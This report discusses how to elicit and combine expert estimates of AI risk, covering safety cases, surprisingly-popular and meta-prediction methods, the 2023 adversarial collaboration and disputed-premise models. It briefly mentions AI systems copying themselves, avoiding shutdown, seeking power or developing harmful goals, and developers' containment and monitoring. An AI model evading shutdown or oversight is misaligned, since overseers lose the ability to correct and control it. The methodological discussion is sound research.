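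Jackson and colleagues argue that researchers rely on expert elicitation partly because existing tests are poor. Most tests measure isolated tasks under controlled conditions, whereas real attackers adapt and combine several methods. A company controls its own system and can run more realistic tests, so it should test what it can rather than ask a panel to guess the results.

### What developers and reviewers need

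A developer deciding whether to release a system needs the best available estimate of what will happen if it does, which favours aiming for accuracy over representing expert opinion. If the developer knows that its experts usually underestimate what its systems can do, it should correct for that, even if none of them would accept the corrected figure.

Reviewers, such as regulators, outside assessors or an internal safety team, have to decide whether the developer's argument holds up against serious objections. Suppose the developer in the ransomware example will release its system only if the expected damage is below $150 million a year. Four of its five experts accept the figures that led to $65 million. The fifth disagrees only about the number of criminal groups, and thinks the system will attract enough amateurs to make it 300 instead of 60. That raises the expected damage to $324 million.

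The mean of the five estimates is about $117 million, so a developer that trusts all five experts equally could release the system. A reviewer should notice that the decision depends on one disputed number, the number of groups that will use the system. The pooled estimate alone does not show this. If the other figures stay the same, the damage reaches $150 million at about 139 groups, so the reviewer can ask what evidence the developer has that fewer groups will use it. The developer might look for data on similar tools, sell only to verified customers, or release the system gradually and watch who uses it.

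Safety case reviewers' needs are closer to the community aim, particularly its later version, in which a study represents every technically defensible interpretation. But reviewers need to know the range of serious views more than how many people hold each one. A lone dissenter, who might get a weight of 1/100 in a seismic study and hardly affect the result, may have found the flaw that overturns a safety case's argument.

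But reviewers can't let every objection block a release. If each of 20 experts has an independent 10% chance of raising a mistaken objection, the chance of at least one mistaken objection is 88%. A reasonable rule is that experts must support an objection with evidence or clear reasoning, and the developer must then answer it in writing.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so inconclusive evidence favours delaying release, whereas it would favour release if critics had to show that the system was dangerous. The developer therefore needs stronger evidence than it would for other uses of a risk model. Rough or low estimates may be adequate for choosing between safeguards, as Jackson and colleagues point out, but enforcing a limit on risk may require cautious assumptions and upper bounds.

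Current risk models are poor at providing upper bounds. Workshop participants thought many of them give something closer to a lower bound, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method for cyberattacks alone, but modelled only some of them. They also leave out any routes to a successful attack that they haven't identified, and warn that the method probably underestimates the total where rare, extreme losses dominate. If such a model puts the risk below the company's limit, it shows only that the modelled scenarios are tolerable, and the developer still has to allow for the scenarios left out.

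### Staff panels and conflicts of interest

Employees often know an AI system better than anyone outside the company. But they may lose money or status if it isn't released, and those who have spent a year making it safe may overrate their own work. Averaging their estimates won't remove a bias they all share, so adding more employees may improve the pooled estimate less than adding one well-informed outsider.

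Companies should also ask their experts for probabilities rather than votes. Suppose a company asks ten employees whether a new system has crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities. Each thinks there is a 30% chance that it has, so all ten answer "no", and the tally doesn't show that their average estimate is 30%. If extra safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent a $200 million loss if the system has crossed the threshold, they are worth buying at any probability above 5%, which is well below the employees' estimate.

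A small panel can also miss a minority view. If one in five qualified employees believes the system is dangerous, a random panel of ten has an 11% chance of including none of them. Managers seldom choose panels at random, and employees who disagree with a planned release may be reluctant to say so under their own names.

Companies' published thresholds often lead to yes-or-no judgments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) states, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reached this view after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, and the threshold requires stronger safeguards. The statement gives the company's own belief, which is what a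 developer needs to act. But a company could use the same words whether it was 60% or 99% sure.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* criticises company thresholds for such cut-offs and for vague words like "meaningful" and "significant". Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, refers to an ability to "significantly enhance" sophisticated and destructive cyberattacks. Two experts might agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether its help is significant, and more discussion of the evidence would not settle that. A few thresholds are more precise, such as one used by the AI company Magic, which includes at least a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new security flaws or breaking critical infrastructure.

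Safety cases are still new in AI. By 2025 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to include them in their safety policies, according to Murray and colleagues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced systems. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company contains systems in sealed computing environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and protects against misuse and misalignment after release.

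OpenAI has also brought in four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to independently evaluate its systems' alignment, safeguards and monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026). The rules for these assessments cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and publication.

Like the participatory reviewers of seismic studies, reviewers who work inside a company can catch problems early but may lose some independence. Their value as a check depends largely on what happens when they disagree with the company. If they can publish a serious objection that the company has rejected, regulators and customers can judge the company's answer.

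## Can one study report both?

A single study can serve both a developer that wants a forecast and a reviewer who wants the range of serious views if it publishes the two results separately. To get both results, organisers can ask each expert two questions and map the reasons experts disagree.

### Asking experts about each other

A study can ask each expert both "What do you believe?" and "What do informed colleagues believe?" Experts in a seismic study already answer both, because the integrator wants to know whether the panel is typical of its field. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the gap between the answers to look for the truth when most people are wrong. Its method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

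Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, give the example of whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Most people say east, because most of Nevada is east of most of California, but Reno is in fact further west. Suppose 30% of people know this and expect, on average, that 15% of others will also say "west". The remaining 70% expect only 10% to say "west". The average prediction is

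0.30 × 15% + 0.70 × 10% = 11.5%

The actual share is 30%, so "west" is surprisingly popular and the method picks the right answer. It works because people who know an uncommon fact usually also know the common mistake, while people who make the mistake don't know they are missing a fact.

Votes alone can't reveal this, even if everyone also reports their confidence. Prelec and colleagues prove it with a model in which people who reason perfectly from what they know answer two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

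| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are identical, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right. The predictions differ because people know how others would vote in each case. If Philadelphia were the capital, 95% would say so, but only 67% did. Columbia also got 67%, far more than the 17% it would have got if it were not the capital.

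### Tests of the method

Prelec and colleagues tried the method on 490 questions with known answers, and it made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors, and made 14% fewer on general knowledge.

Their test on artwork prices is closest to the problem of rare events. Expensive works are rare, so people lean towards a low price when they see an unfamiliar painting, and a vote counts that shared caution once per voter. Faced with a $100,000 work, the average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect accepted "expensive" once about a quarter of the panel voted for it.

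The results are weaker for events that haven't happened yet. Rutchick and colleagues compared the method with majority votes and with statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight. The table shows how often each was right.

| Events | Who predicted | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games | All participants | 54% | 51% | 62% |
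| | Top scorers on a football quiz | 59% | 60% | 62% |
| 110 US election races in 2018 | All participants | 79% | 80% | 86% |
| | Top scorers on a politics quiz | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly knowledgeable fans | 66% | 67% | 68% |

The method beat the majority vote in all three knowledgeable groups, but only by about 12 correct predictions out of 791, which could easily be luck. Rutchick and colleagues summarise an earlier study of football predictions in which the majority vote did better. The method also did worse than the majority vote among people who merely rated themselves as experts on politics, so an analyst would need a way to test expertise.

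### Why it is unproven for AI catastrophe

Prelec and colleagues point out that their method can be used on questions whose answers nobody can verify, such as what would have happened under a different policy. That makes it attractive for estimating the risk of AI catastrophe, but its theoretical guarantee requires an infinite number of respondents who reason perfectly and enough evidence in the world to settle the question (McCoy and Prelec, 2016). This subject doesn't meet those conditions. Some people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but nobody has comparable evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

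Suppose a panel predicts that 5% of its members will answer "yes" to that question, and 10% do. The method would pick "yes", although nine in ten experts disagree. The extra "yes" votes might come from people who know something important, or the panel might have misjudged its own members. In the 2022 tournament, strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, and such errors would distort the result.

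The experts' information also has to be fairly independent. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021) propose a related method that also works with more than two possible answers, and it beat the surprisingly popular method in an experiment on forecasting price ranges. But even this method needs most people's information to be roughly independent, and Chen and colleagues warn that it won't be if everyone relies on the same few news sources. Experts on AI risk mostly draw on the same published arguments.

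A government usually wants a probability rather than a yes or no. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, weight each person's probability by its distance from the average they expect others to give. They reason that people with valuable private information know their view is unusual. After extremizing, the method scored about 6 points higher than a simple average, on a scale of 0 to 100, across 500 school-science statements. Half of those statements were true, so the test provides little evidence about how well the method works for events with a probability of 1%.

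For rare events, the method tends to give a lone worried expert more influence than a lone sceptic, whichever of them is better informed, because no estimate can go below 0%. Suppose four experts put a risk at 2% and expect an average of 3%, while a fifth says 20% and expects an average of 4%. The distances between their own estimates and the averages they expect are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 points, so the fifth expert gets 80% of the weight and the pooled figure is 16.4%, compared with a simple average of 5.6%. If the fifth expert instead said 0% and expected an average of 3%, the distance would be only 3 points and the weight 43%.

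### One gap, two corrections

Even if the method were proven, an analyst would need to keep the two results apart, because the two aims can require opposite corrections. Suppose a panel's estimates average 6%, but its members think that informed colleagues would average 4%. A seismic integrator would lower the estimate towards 4% to match the field. An analyst who wants accuracy might use minimal pivoting, which Martinie and colleagues also tested. This procedure treats the gap as information that the field doesn't have and adds the two percentage points to the panel's average, giving 8%.

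The wording of the second question matters too. The integrator's version is about the whole field, whereas minimal pivoting needs predictions about the other respondents. If the panel isn't a fair sample of the field, these are different questions and organisers should ask both.

Experts can easily confuse such questions with their own beliefs, as the LEAP survey showed when its organisers reported a forecast of panellists' votes as a probability of rapid AI progress. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through the difference. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also thinks the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress had been rapid, and 20% of the time if it had not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

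0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

At least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted to answering the wrong question. The organisers replied that they had asked about the panel because they can score those answers in 2030. That is a good reason to ask about the panel, but not to leave out the direct question. titotal recommends asking for the expert's own probability and adding separate questions about the panel.

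For now, the answers about colleagues are most useful as a check on the sample. An analyst could also publish a forecast based on the gap, but should label it experimental.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Numbers don't show why experts disagree. In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism community.

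Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had moved from 25% to 20% among the concerned and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

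Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely, and both put the chance of AI that outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances (40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics) to a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years.

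The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and change their estimates as much as possible. The institute illustrates a fairly strong crux with a concerned person who starts at 25%. An event with a 20% chance of happening would lower this person's estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise the estimate to 29.7%. (The weighted average of the two is still 25%, as it must be if the person's estimates are consistent.)

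The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if a group found this, and the concerned group would become less worried if none did. But the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to only 21.5. Most cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group wanted to know about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

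These estimates are more than three years old and come from 22 people, so they don't show what experts think now. The collaboration is still a useful model, because it identified reasons for the disagreement that a survey would have missed. For example, the sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group gave such arguments more weight.

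Other adversarial collaborations have also tended to clarify disputes more than settle them. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports the experiences of 29 scholars from 13 projects. The projects usually led to a better understanding of the problem, without a clear winner. About 34% of the scholars said beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. All 29 had completed their projects, so the survey leaves out collaborations that broke down.

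### Models of disputed premises

Analysts can also build the disagreement into a model. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map the main hypotheses in the debate about AI catastrophe and show how each depends on others. The map covers routes to highly capable AI, whether AI could rapidly improve itself, whether trained systems might develop goals of their own, how much safety research would help, and how people might lose control. It builds on an earlier diagram of disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Users can enter probabilities for each premise in the project's software.

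An invented example shows what such a model adds. Suppose two experts agree that the risk of catastrophe is 30% if advanced AI tends to develop harmful goals, and 0.1% if it doesn't. One gives that premise a 70% chance and the other 2%:

- 0.70 × 30% + 0.30 × 0.1% = 21%
- 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.7%

Their whole disagreement comes from one premise, so a government would know to fund research on that premise. A reader who gives the premise a 20% chance can put that into the model and get a forecast of about 6%. The map represents the community's opinion by showing which premises informed people dispute, and it helps with accuracy by showing what evidence would change the forecast.

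Such models depend on somebody's choice of premises, and an expert who rejects that framework may have no way to express the disagreement within it. A general belief that the world changes slowly is also hard to reduce to one premise, because it affects nearly all of them.

### What the report would contain

The invented panel of ten experts, whose answers run from 0.1% to 90%, can serve as an example. As before, a precaution that costs $80 billion is worth buying if the risk is above 8%.

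| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sample | 40 people invited, 11 replied. Six of them work on AI safety, and none works at a leading AI company. |
| Excluded answers | One answer of 60%, from an expert who had mass unemployment in mind. It would have raised the mean from 18.4% to 22.1% and left the median at 5%. |
| Expert opinion | Median 5%. The middle six answers run from 1% to 20%, and all ten from 0.1% to 90%. |
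| Reasons for low estimates | AI will advance slowly enough for people to correct mistakes. |
| Reasons for high estimates | AI may develop harmful goals before anyone can detect them. |
| Forecast | 5.8%, the geometric mean of the odds, a rule chosen before the experts answered. |
| Track record | The rule beat the ordinary mean on 899 resolved Metaculus questions. Nobody has tested it on catastrophes. |
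| Effect on the decision | The forecast is below 8%, so the government would not buy the precaution. With the ordinary mean it would. Four of the ten experts put the risk above 8%. |

A study that reports both expert opinion and a forecast needs separate rules for whose answers to include in each. For expert opinion, it should exclude an answer only if the expert answered a different question or can't support the answer, and it should report how the exclusion changes the result. For the forecast, it may also exclude experts with poor track records or add superforecasters from outside the field.

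The last row may show that the choice of aim doesn't matter. One sceptic in the 2023 collaboration thought the same policy was right whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. If every defensible figure leads to the same decision, the report should include that finding, and readers can ignore the argument about formulas.

### Cost, misquotation and convenient numbers

Producing both results takes more work. An expert can answer a second question in a few minutes, but mapping the experts' reasons takes much longer. If the median participant's hours were typical, the 2023 collaboration took its participants about 1,200 hours in total. Scholars in other adversarial collaborations also said these took more effort at the start than ordinary projects. Organisers could do the mapping every few years and update the numbers more often with a short survey. For a small decision, even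 that may not be worth the money, and a study with one clearly stated aim would be enough.

As titotal notes, many readers will quote only one number. Publishing two results gives them more numbers to confuse, and a footnote won't prevent that confusion, because the LEAP organisers' footnote itself misdescribed the question. It would help to put both results in one sentence that journalists can copy, such as "The median expert says 5%, four in ten say more than 8%, and our separate forecast is 5.8%." Some people will still shorten it, but readers also misread studies that publish only one number, and those reports contain nothing to correct them.

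The most serious objection is that sponsors will pick whichever result suits them. A company that opposes the precaution could quote the median of 5%, and a campaign group could quote the mean of 18.4%. Organisers can limit this by stating, before they collect answers, how they will pool them and which result will inform which decision. They should also disclose how the sponsor influenced the sample, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it reported that its funder's staff had recommended participants.

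A study with a single aim is no safer from selective reporting, since its sponsor can choose the convenient aim before commissioning it, and outsiders never see the other result. When a report contains both results, opponents can at least point to the one the sponsor doesn't mention.
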